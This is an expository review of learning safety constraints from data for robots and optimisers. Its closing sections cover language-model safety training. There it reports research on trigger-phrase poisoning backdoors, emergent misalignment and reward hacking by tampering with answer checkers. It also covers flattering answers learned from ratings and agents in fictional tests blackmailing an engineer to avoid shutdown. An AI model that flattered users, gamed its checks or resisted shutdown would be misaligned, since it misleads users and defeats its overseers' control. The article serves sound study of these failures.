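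CF-KKT relies more heavily on its dynamics model, because the altered actions lead away from the data the model was trained on. In the robot tests, actions ranged from −1 to 1 and the random changes had a standard deviation of 2, so more than 60 per cent of the altered actions ended up at −1 or 1. The cheetah's violations rose from 54 to 80 per 1,000 when the predicted stretches were lengthened from 24 to 48 steps. Accumulating prediction errors could explain the rise, but results varied so much between runs that it may be due to chance.

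An inaccurate reward did more obvious damage. Replacing the true reward formula with a neural network trained to predict the reward raised violations by the ant with the joint limit from 15 to 89 per 1,000. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well lowered this to 67, but that requires the true formula, which engineers would not have if they needed to learn the reward.

### Learning safe behaviour without a constraint

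*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, February 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that trains a robot's behaviour directly, without trying to recover the constraint. A network estimates how closely each state resembles the demonstrated ones. If a state looks unfamiliar, the algorithm applies a penalty and limits the state's estimated value to that of a similar demonstrated state. The robot therefore has little incentive to explore unfamiliar states for reward, and some incentive to return to familiar ones.

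They recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The table compares the results with VICRL, a constraint-inference method from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and with an algorithm that ignores safety. Each cell gives the safety cost (lower is better), then the reward.

| Task | Human | SafeQIL | VICRL | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
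| Reach a goal | 0 / 11.4 | 34.2 / 5.3 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 49.2 / 27.5 |
| Circle within a boundary | 0 / 24.3 | 29.3 / 27.1 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 392.2 / 58.8 |
| Press buttons | 0 / 14.1 | 70.1 / −3.8 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 299.3 / 19.5 |
| Push an object | 0 / 7.5 | 57.2 / −0.6 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 245.4 / 1.5 |

SafeQIL had a lower safety cost than the unconstrained algorithm in every task. VICRL, which infers constraints explicitly, had a lower cost than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks, although Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently reduces costs compared with explicit constraint inference. SafeQIL's advantage over VICRL is that it gave up less reward in the two hardest tasks. Its reward in those tasks was still negative, while the human demonstrators did well at no safety cost.

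These costs are not comparable with CF-KKT's violation rates because the tasks differ. The methods also suit different purposes. CF-KKT learns a constraint without operating the robot, and engineers can examine that constraint and apply it to another task. SafeQIL avoids having to choose among many possible constraints, but its result is specific to one task, and it trains over a million steps of interaction, in which the robot can behave unsafely.

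### How faulty demonstrations bias the constraint

How too few demonstrations affect the inferred constraints depends on how the algorithm treats places that no demonstrator visited. Maximum-likelihood inference tends to forbid them. If the bottom middle square is the only forbidden one in the grid, each demonstrator has a 29 per cent chance of passing through the top middle square and so proving that it is open. The chance that no demonstrator passes through it is 71 per cent with one demonstration and 3 per cent with ten. Scobee and Sastry likewise found fewer false constraints as they added demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold, the fit was very good but many of the constraints were false.

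An algorithm that allows whatever the evidence does not forbid makes the opposite error. It misses any limit that no demonstrator had a reason to approach, such as the speed limit in the example of the driver who prefers 12 m/s. A small dataset is especially likely to lack evidence of rules that matter only in emergencies.

Demonstrators who share one style usually make the learned constraint too restrictive, because the algorithm can learn their habits as constraints. Kim and colleagues had a simulated ant learn the walls of a maze from demonstrations. In their 10-by-10 map of the results, demonstrations of a single task produced a constraint that included every real wall but also marked 15 of the 64 open squares as walls. These false walls would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Data from all ten tasks together reproduced the map correctly. Learning a separate constraint from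 each task and averaging them did not work, because many false walls appeared in more than one constraint. More demonstrations of the same task would not have helped much either.

Variety in the demonstrations can also make learning harder. Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of their tasks with two, four and eight times as many demonstrations and report that performance generally worsened. They suggest that the human demonstrator's style drifted between sessions, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. The results in their tables are mixed. In the goal task, quadrupling the data left SafeQIL's cost unchanged and doubled its reward. In the pushing task, its cost rose from 57 to 100. They ran each experiment only three times and did not test their explanation directly, for example by comparing a large dataset from a single session with a large dataset from several sessions.

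Demonstrators who sometimes break the rule make the inferred constraint too permissive. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm discards any constraint that even one demonstration violates, so if one person in a thousand cuts through the bottom middle square, the algorithm treats that square as permitted. Engineers could remove the bad demonstrations first, but they would need to know which ones are bad. Soft constraints, such as those that Gaurav and colleagues inferred from motorway traffic, can tolerate occasional violations. Kim and colleagues' single-task method also tolerates them because it requires the robot only to be as safe as the expert, so if the expert breaks the rule on 2 per cent of steps, the robot may do so too.

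If the algorithm's model of the dynamics is wrong, the algorithm can miss a real constraint or infer a false one. Suppose a van carrying eggs never brakes harder than 4 m/s², although it could brake at 6. If the model assumes that the van's limit is 4 m/s², braking gently loses no reward, and the algorithm misses the rule against braking harder. Another van that can brake at 6 m/s² will then break the eggs. If the recorded van's limit really is 4 m/s² and the model assumes 6, the algorithm infers a rule against harder braking that does not exist.

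A correctly inferred rule can also be wrong for a different vehicle. From 10 m/s, a van that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 m to stop, so its driver might always start braking 12.5 m before the stop line at a junction. A heavier van that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 16.7 m, so it would stop 4.2 m past the line if it followed the same rule. The constraint "do not cross the line" would still apply to the heavier van.

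### Barrier functions and coverage

One family of methods makes the amount of data needed explicit. A control barrier function h is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. An action is acceptable if

rate of change of h + α × h ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. Suppose h is a robot's distance from the edge of a platform and α is 0.5 per second. The robot may then approach at 1 m/s when it is 2 m away, but only at 0.1 m/s when it is 0.2 m away. If an acceptable action exists everywhere in the region, the robot can always stay inside it.

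*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2020) describes how to fit such a function to recorded states and actions. Training can check the inequality only at the samples, so the method needs a way to cover the points between them. Let q(x) be the left-hand side of the inequality at state x. Training makes q at least γ at every sample, where γ is a safety margin. Suppose also that q changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that every point of the region lies within a distance ε of some sample. Then at any point

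q(x) ≥ γ − L × ε

This is never negative if ε ≤ γ/L, so the inequality holds throughout the region. With a margin of 0.1 and an L of 2 per metre, there must be a sample within 5 cm of every point. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) uses the same argument to prove that h is negative throughout the surrounding area that the barrier must exclude.

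Covering a state space is difficult because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Along a line 1 m long, ten evenly spaced points are enough to be within 5 cm of everywhere. Ten points per axis means 100 samples in two dimensions and a million in six. Even a million samples would leave some places more than 5 cm from the nearest sample, because the corners of a grid cell are farther from its centre in higher dimensions. Keeping everywhere within 5 cm on an evenly spaced grid in six dimensions would take 25 points per axis, or 244 million samples. The simulated ant in the CF-KKT experiments has 27 state variables, so ten points per axis would mean 10²⁷ samples, compared with the 50,000 expert steps available.

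Engineers with fewer samples can shrink the region until the data cover it, which makes the constraint over-cautious but keeps the guarantee. If they keep the larger region, the barrier may be over-permissive in the gaps. The guarantee also depends on L, which reflects the real dynamics as well as the fitted function. A patch of oil narrower than the spacing between samples can change the dynamics abruptly, so an L estimated from those samples would be too low.

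A robot's movements usually occupy a small part of the space of possible states, so covering that part may take far fewer samples than covering the whole space. Kim and colleagues argue that a constraint need only be accurate where the robot will go, which supports this view. But optimising for reward may take the robot outside that part, since an optimiser tends to exploit states that a constraint wrongly permits.

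## Errors in a learned constraint when an optimiser uses it

An optimiser is a program that searches for the best action its constraints permit, such as the cheapest way to run a reactor or the quickest route across a room. Engineers usually judge a learned constraint by its accuracy on test data, which reflects how it handles typical actions. But an optimiser rarely chooses a typical action, because its search tends to end where the constraint wrongly permits an action that scores well.

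### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a reactor must stay at or below 200 °C, and hotter settings make more product. A fitted model predicts the temperature of each setting, and its random errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C. Suppose also that 1,000 of the possible settings would actually reach 205 °C, and that they would all make the same amount of product, more than any safe setting. The model underestimates a temperature by 5 °C or more only 0.6 per cent of the time, so it rejects 99.4 per cent of such settings. But if its errors are independent, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that it permits at least one of the 1,000, in which case the optimiser will choose an unsafe setting.

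The most favourable of 1,000 independent errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations, or 6.5 °C here. Decision analysts call the resulting bias the optimiser's curse. Doubling the size of the errors doubles the bias, while increasing the number of options from a thousand to a million raises it only by half, to 4.9 standard deviations. Neighbouring settings also tend to have similar errors, so a million finely spaced settings may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

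Sparse data make the problem worse. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 settings lie at the edge of the data and have typical errors of 6 °C instead of 2 °C. The largest error that makes a setting look safer than it is then averages 15 °C among those 100, compared with 6.4 °C among the other 900, so the optimiser will almost always pick one of the 100.

The same selection occurs when developers train a language model to score well on a learned reward model, but it is easier to measure in engineering, where a simulator can supply the true answer.

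### How large the errors become

Constraint learning, as researchers in optimisation use the term, means fitting a model to recorded outcomes and giving it to an optimiser as a constraint. Unlike the demonstrations in the previous section, the records include an outcome for every action, good or bad. The problem has the form

minimise cost(x) subject to the known limits on x and ĥ(x) ≥ threshold

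where x is the action and ĥ is the fitted model. Engineers first rewrite the model in a form the optimiser can solve exactly. A decision tree, for example, sorts actions into boxes and makes one prediction for each box, so the optimiser looks for the cheapest action in any box whose prediction meets the threshold.

Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, applied this to food aid for Syria. The optimiser had to find the cheapest basket of 25 foods that met nutritional needs and scored at least 0.5 for palatability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models learned to predict palatability from 121,589 baskets that a simulator had scored. The simulator then scored the baskets the optimiser chose for 100 sets of prices. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the predictions. The last column is for an optimiser that had to stay within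 the range of the data.

| Model | Cross-validation | Chosen baskets | Chosen baskets, within the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Decision tree | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Neural network | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

An error of 0.5 makes a threshold of 0.5 almost meaningless. Gradient-boosted trees were far more accurate than linear regression in cross-validation but hardly more accurate on the baskets the optimiser chose. A shortage of data cannot explain this, since the models had over 100,000 examples.

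*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had optimisers and AI agents design wings, mostly with the help of a fast learned model that suggested which candidates to simulate in detail. They requested 6,629 airflow simulations, of which 4,009 produced no score. About two-thirds of these failures occurred because the software could not build a usable grid around the wing. Classifiers trained to predict such failures had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 in cross-validation but 0.41 to 0.75 on the wings the optimisers proposed, where the lowest score was worse than random guessing (0.5). A failed simulation leaves engineers without evidence that the wing is safe, though it does not prove that the wing is unsafe.

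*HFORD* (2026) presents a method for designing radio-chip components. It uses the term "optimization illusion" for designs that an accurate learned model predicts to be nearly perfect but that fail in a full electromagnetic simulation.

### Trust regions

A trust region limits the optimiser to actions that resemble the data. The last column of the food table used the convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of the recorded actions:

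x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, where every λ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1

In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data points.

Limiting each variable to its recorded range does not stop an optimiser from choosing an unrealistic combination of values. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, trained a neural network to predict critics' scores from a wine's chemistry, then searched for the wine with the highest predicted score. More acidic wines have a lower pH, but the optimiser's wine broke this relationship, even though each value was within its recorded range. Adding a trust region produced a wine that followed the relationship.

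The hull can still include regions with no data. For example, if a plant has run only at 150 °C and 2 bar and at 250 °C and 6 bar, the hull includes 200 °C at 4 bar. Maragno and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the data into clusters and drawing a hull around each. Shi and colleagues compared several kinds of trust region on seven test functions and got the best results with isolation forests, which split the data at random and treat a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

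A trust region also cannot correct a constraint that measures the wrong thing. Maragno and colleagues used their method to choose chemotherapy for groups of patients with stomach cancer. Under the treatments that doctors gave, 81 per cent of the groups stayed within the limit for blood toxicity. When the optimiser had to limit only the overall rate of severe side effects, the share fell to 71 per cent. With a separate limit for each side effect, it was 82 per cent. These percentages come from other models' predictions, not from patients, but they illustrate how an optimiser can meet an overall limit while making one component worse.

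Dynamic constraint learning (Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil, 2026) fits a new, simple model at each step of the search instead of one model for the whole range. It fits each model to the recorded actions nearest to the current one, then moves to the best permitted action inside their convex hull.

One test used 100 noisy measurements of a constraint whose true value must not exceed zero. With a single model fitted to all the data, the optimiser chose a point where the true value was 32,293. Dynamic learning did far better, but only 6 of the 30 points it visited satisfied the constraint. Of the 16 points whose local models had low test error, 10 violated it, nine of them by less than 1. The hull may have contributed as much to the improvement as the local models, because the single model's solution was far outside the region that the local search covered.

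In a version of the food-basket problem, the method fitted small decision trees to between 600 and 1,200 examples at a time and found the same basket as a neural network trained on 5,000 examples. Öztekin and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet certify that a solution is feasible. Solutions often lie exactly at the edge of the fitted constraint, where a small error in the fit can mean that they violate the true constraint, so they need a safety margin.

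### Ensembles

One way to obtain a margin is to check each solution against several models. Maragno and colleagues train a set of models, each on a different random sample of the records, and accept a solution only if at most a fraction α of the models predict a violation. In a test with 25 decision trees and 1,000 food baskets, reducing α from 50 per cent to zero raised the true palatability of the chosen baskets by 11.3 per cent and their cost by 2.5 per cent. The trees predicted a 20.8 per cent gain in palatability, so they overestimated the benefit even when none of them predicted a violation.

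Models that learn from the same records can easily make the same mistake. If the records leave out the longest skids, all 25 models will underestimate stopping distances. Larger ensembles also slow the optimisation, and the method includes no rule for choosing how many models engineers need for a given level of safety.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the margin from errors on data that the model has not seen. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, applied it to a reactor that turns methane into benzene and hydrogen. The optimiser had to find the cheapest design with a product flow of at least 50. This is a production target, but the same mathematics applies to a safety limit. With 1,000 simulated records and a target of 90 per cent, the procedure is:

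1. Fit a model ĥ to 800 of the records to predict the flow.
2. Fit a second model û to the sizes of the first model's errors, to estimate how wrong ĥ tends to be for each design.
3. For each of the other 200 records, divide the actual error by the error that û predicts. This ratio is the record's score.
4. Sort the 200 scores from smallest to largest and call the 181st q.
5. Permit a design only if ĥ(x) − q × û(x) ≥ 50.

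If q is 1.8 and the expected error for a design is 1.5, for example, the predicted flow must be at least 52.7.

The choice of the 181st score is based on ranking. If a new record comes from the same source as the 200, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the lowest 181 is therefore 181/201, or just over 90 per cent. This holds even if ĥ is a poor model, although the margin may then be so wide that no design passes.

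Ovalle and colleagues tested the method on 100 versions of the problem with different costs, using neural networks, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and trees with linear models in their leaves. They checked each chosen design against the reactor equations. No single model reached the 90 per cent target. Among ensembles of 5 to 50 models, only those made of neural networks came close. The conformal method met the target with all four types of model but raised operating cost by about 7 per cent. With neural networks, it was about a hundred times faster than the ensembles.

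The conformal method set aside a fifth of the data for calibration, so its models were slightly less accurate than the single models. It still succeeded because its margin more than made up for the lost accuracy.

In a second test, on food baskets, the conformal method was again the only one to reach 90 per cent, and its baskets cost about 1 per cent more. However, the "true" palatability in that test came from another neural network.

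The 100 problems for each type of model shared one set of calibration records, so they are not 100 independent tests of the guarantee. A different set of 200 records might have given a larger or smaller margin.

### What the conformal guarantee assumes

The ranking argument applies to a design drawn at random, not to one that an optimiser has selected. To extend it to selected designs, Ovalle and colleagues assume that, among designs that truly meet the requirement, and separately among those that do not, whether the method permits a design is independent of whether its predicted interval contains the true value. They consider this reasonable in their setting but say it could fail if the permitted designs are concentrated where the intervals are unreliable.

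The independence assumption implies that the method never permits an unacceptable design, which is a stronger claim than the guarantee itself. The method permits a design only if the whole interval is on the acceptable side of the limit. An unacceptable design's true value is on the other side, so the design cannot both be permitted and have a correct interval. Two events that cannot happen together are independent only if one of them never happens. At least 90 per cent of the intervals are correct, so the event that never happens must be the method permitting an unacceptable design.

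Without the assumption, calibrating separately on unacceptable designs still gives a weaker but useful limit. The method permits at most about 10 per cent of unacceptable designs drawn at random. Suppose 800 of 1,000 random designs are unacceptable, and the method permits 80 of them along with half of the 200 acceptable ones. Then 80 of the 180 permitted designs, or 44 per cent, are unacceptable before the optimiser chooses among them. The reactor data were similarly imbalanced, with at most about a fifth of the records meeting the target. The method did much better in the reactor study than in this example, so the experimental results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

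Distributional shift also undermines the ranking argument. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests a system that answers requests to a virtual assistant only when it is confident enough. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30 per cent of the total, the share of its answers that were correct fell to 75.3 per cent. Reweighting the calibration data with the right proportions raised this to 93.5 per cent, but the system then answered only 45.5 per cent of requests. Reweighting could not correct a concept shift. Recalibrating with fresh labels helped when the shift was mild, but roughly halved the share of requests answered. When the shift was twice as severe, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

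Large weights also reduce the effective sample size, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that capping them generally introduces bias. An optimiser is an extreme case because it selects a single action, which the calibration records probably do not contain.

### The scenario approach

Another method allows for the optimiser's selection from the start. In the scenario approach, which Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) explain in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, engineers draw N situations at random and find the best design that works in all of them. The number they need is

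N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d)

Here ε is the largest acceptable share of situations in which the design fails, β is the chance of drawing samples that lead to a design whose failure share exceeds ε, and d is the number of quantities the optimiser can adjust. With ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 5, the formula gives 200 × (13.8 + 5), or about 3,800 samples. An exact version of the condition reduces this to about 2,300.

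Lowering β to 10⁻¹² for extra confidence raises the number of samples needed only to about 6,500. Setting a stricter failure rate, with ε at 10⁻⁸ and the other values kept the same, would take 3.8 billion samples.

The formula applies to convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. At most d of the samples determine the solution to such a problem, and the solution also satisfies the rest, which serve almost as a test set. If d is 1, the exact condition is (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which gives the rule of three when β is 5 per cent. Constraints that contain neural networks are generally not convex, but Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory to non-convex problems and other ways of making decisions.

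In one example, Campi and colleagues designed a controller for a system whose properties were uncertain. They drew 5,206 random versions of the system and found the controller with the lowest worst-case noise across them. The theory guaranteed that this noise level would hold for all but 1 per cent of possible versions, with a 10⁻¹⁰ chance that the guarantee was wrong.

The scenario approach's guarantee depends on independent samples from the operating distribution, so 3,800 stops on dry roads cannot support a claim about wet roads. Engineers must also be able to determine whether any given design would have succeeded in each sampled situation. They can do this for a following distance if they know how hard both cars could brake, but not for a food basket that nobody has tasted. The scenario approach therefore does not remove the errors of a fitted palatability model.

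### A planner with faulty models

A wrong constraint can also stop a machine from doing anything useful. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, October 2026) simulated a point moving across a square workspace towards a goal, with a round obstacle in the way. The planner repeatedly generates random sequences of moves, keeps those that best satisfy the constraints, and generates new ones similar to them. The researchers gave the planner constraints and models of motion of varying quality and ran each version five times. Negative distances in the table mean the point entered the obstacle or left the workspace.

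| Information given to the planner | Closest distance to goal | Smallest distance to obstacle | Smallest distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact constraints and motion | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Constraints learned from the whole workspace | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Constraints learned from the left half only | 3.31 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Exact constraints with random noise added | 3.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
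| Exact constraints, speed wrong by 80% | 0.23 | −0.27 | −0.45 |

The network trained on the left half had to extrapolate to the area around the goal and part of the obstacle. It wrongly marked safe areas as dangerous, and the planner stalled. With the wrong speed, the planner reached the goal but broke the constraints in three of the five runs.

Roldan Sanchez and colleagues conclude that errors in the constraint lead to excessive caution, and errors in the model of motion lead to danger. Their evidence is five runs in one simple world, which cannot establish a general rule. Extrapolation has no inherent bias towards caution, so a network trained on different data might have marked the obstacle as safe.

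The planner rejects a path if any of its eight steps looks unsafe, which may be why noise made it more cautious. If each step has independent noise, the worst-looking of eight equally safe steps appears about 0.5 closer to danger than it is. Choosing the best-looking of many paths has the opposite effect, as in the example with 1,000 reactor settings, so the direction of the overall error depends on which effect is larger.

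The effect of these errors also depends on what the planner puts first. In a harder simulated task, an arm had to push a block past an obstacle. A planner that put progress first and avoiding the obstacle second was in the forbidden area 0.5 per cent of the time with exact information, and 10.4 per cent of the time when it used learned models of both motion and constraints. A planner that put the constraints first was there 0.4 per cent of the time in both cases, but it left the block about five times as far from its goal with the learned models as with exact information.

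Stalling is safe only for a machine that can stand still. In another experiment, the moving point had momentum and started 1.6 units from the obstacle. At a speed of 1.4 it needed 0.82 units to stop and steered around the obstacle, but at a speed of 2 it needed 1.67 units and went into the obstacle. Similarly, a car on a motorway that brakes hard for a danger that does not exist can cause a collision with the vehicle behind.

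## Safety training of language models

Developers want a language model to tell the truth, to refuse to help with weapons and to leave the tests unchanged when it writes code. Training stores these limits in the same weights (the model's adjustable numbers) as everything else the model has learned, whereas a planner can check each path against a separate constraint that engineers can inspect. The language model's limits are still learned constraints, because developers estimate them from examples and ratings, and the four faults affect them too.

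### Examples, ratings and classifiers

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller datasets that they have chosen. A safety example is usually a conversation that ends with the answer the developers want, and language models now write many of these. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how the company Anthropic had its model Claude produce one such dataset:

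1. Divide Claude's constitution, a document about how the model should behave, into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user faces a hard decision, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude compare the whole conversation with the relevant section and rewrite the answer.

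Developers also collect ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that fits their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's answers and the original model's, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty acts as a trust region that keeps the new model's answers close to the original's, because the reward model is less reliable on answers unlike those that people rated.

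A safety classifier is a separate model that scores requests or answers for harm, and software blocks those that score above a threshold. A probe is a simpler classifier that takes as input the language model's activations, the numbers the language model computes while processing text.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A safety classifier fits the pattern of the earlier sections well because it is a separate function with a threshold, but the language model itself fits less well. A kitchen robot's owner could easily forget to mention the plates, whereas AI companies publish long documents about how their models should behave, and a model can learn from these as well as from examples. Developers can also write harmful requests and pair them with refusals, so they don't have to infer a limit from safe behaviour alone.

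Gaps in the examples also affect language models differently from algorithms that infer constraints. Those algorithms tend either to forbid or to allow whatever nobody demonstrated. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a language model falls back on its pretraining, which includes science fiction about AI systems that behave badly. As evidence, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a fictional test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

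The most important difference is that a language model's safety limits are not separate from the rest of the model. Fine-tuning it on one subject can therefore change its behavior on others, whereas refitting a reactor's temperature model leaves the reactor's pressure limit unchanged.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Good data usually dilutes bad data. One wrong label in a million has a thousandth of the effect on an average that one in a thousand has. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this dilution can fail to protect language models. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They added a few documents to the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

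With 250 poisoned documents in their training text, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples taught models to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger while still refusing those that did not.

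A clean test record therefore gives little protection, because ordinary test conversations are unlikely to contain the phrase.

The largest of these models is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, so the result doesn't establish that 250 documents would corrupt a leading model. It still removes the main reason to assume that a larger dataset is safer. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

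### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow dataset can change a model's behaviour far outside the dataset's subject, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, reported the effect in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model gave none.

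*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Flawed code alone therefore cannot explain the effect, which seems to depend on whether the answer harms the person who asked.

Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes it to fine-tuning that erodes earlier safety training. But in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found it just as strongly in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, so erosion cannot be the whole cause. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. One pattern that grew stronger corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding this pattern to the original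 GPT-4o made its answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment.

This is good evidence that the model already had a representation of a malicious character and that narrow training strengthened it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they predicted how aligned the later answers would be from activations before the fine-tuning.

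The size and stability of the effect are less clear. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four model families tested, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. In the latter's experiments, a few good examples seemed to restore a model almost at once, but this was largely an artefact of answer length. Wang and colleagues had reported full recovery after about 200 good examples, and it would be worth checking whether length played a part there too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The 20 per cent figure therefore applies to one set of questions and one way of scoring.

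Training on ordinary mistakes appears less dangerous than training on these synthetic datasets. When Wang and colleagues trained models on natural, human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

Diluting bad training examples with good ones can leave a model with misaligned behaviour that standard questions rarely reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. When the questions resembled the coding data, the rate was 22.3 per cent if insecure code made up 20 per cent of the examples, and 25.0 per cent if it made up 90 per cent.

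In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The harmless recipes seem to have narrowed the conditions in which the model gives misaligned answers without eliminating those answers. Mixing in harmless examples is still worthwhile because it reduces the overall rate of misalignment, but a test set that leaves out those conditions will not detect what remains.

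### Ratings and rewards

Ratings measure what raters prefer, which is not always what is true or safe. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) notes that training on evaluators' preferences makes models tend to agree with their users.

The formulas above show how training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. If raters choose a flattering wrong answer over a correct one 60 per cent of the time, the reward model scores the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Full optimisation then multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.41/β). If the original model gave each answer half the time, the new model gives the flattering one 60 per cent of the time when β is 1, the same rate as the raters, and 98 per cent of the time when β is 0.1.

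Models can also earn a high score by exploiting errors in the score, as optimisers do with other learned constraints. This is called reward hacking. Reward hacking is hard to measure when the true quality of an answer is unknown, so researchers often study tasks whose answers can be checked. *Countdown-Code* uses arithmetic puzzles that a model can either solve or get around by tampering with the program that checks its answer. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies software optimisation, where an easily computed test score can improve while real performance stays the same or gets worse. If models exploit even automated tests, which are simpler than reward models, a score based on human preferences is unlikely to be safer.

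### What safety benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 tested only for harms that researchers already knew about, and two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. Most (166) relied mainly or solely on pass rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity scale.

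A refusal rate also does not measure how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. The table shows the results of their formula for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Requests per 100,000 queries | Not refused per 100,000 queries |
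|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

Yu and colleagues give 1,150 and 120 for the last two results, but these figures do not follow from their formula. With the corrected figures, the model would answer about 800 times as many sexual requests as requests about self-harm, although the refusal rates differ by only 13 percentage points. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark prompts. It also leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could do more harm than hundreds of explicit stories.

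### From chat to agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending email or running programs. In 2025 Anthropic reported that agents using models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether Claude's training had accidentally encouraged such actions, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data. Nearly all the environments Anthropic used to train Claude 4 to avoid harm were chats without tools. Further reinforcement learning lowered the rate of misaligned actions, which is evidence against the training having encouraged them.

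The format of the data made some difference by itself. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety chats, the model improved faster on the tests of agents, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

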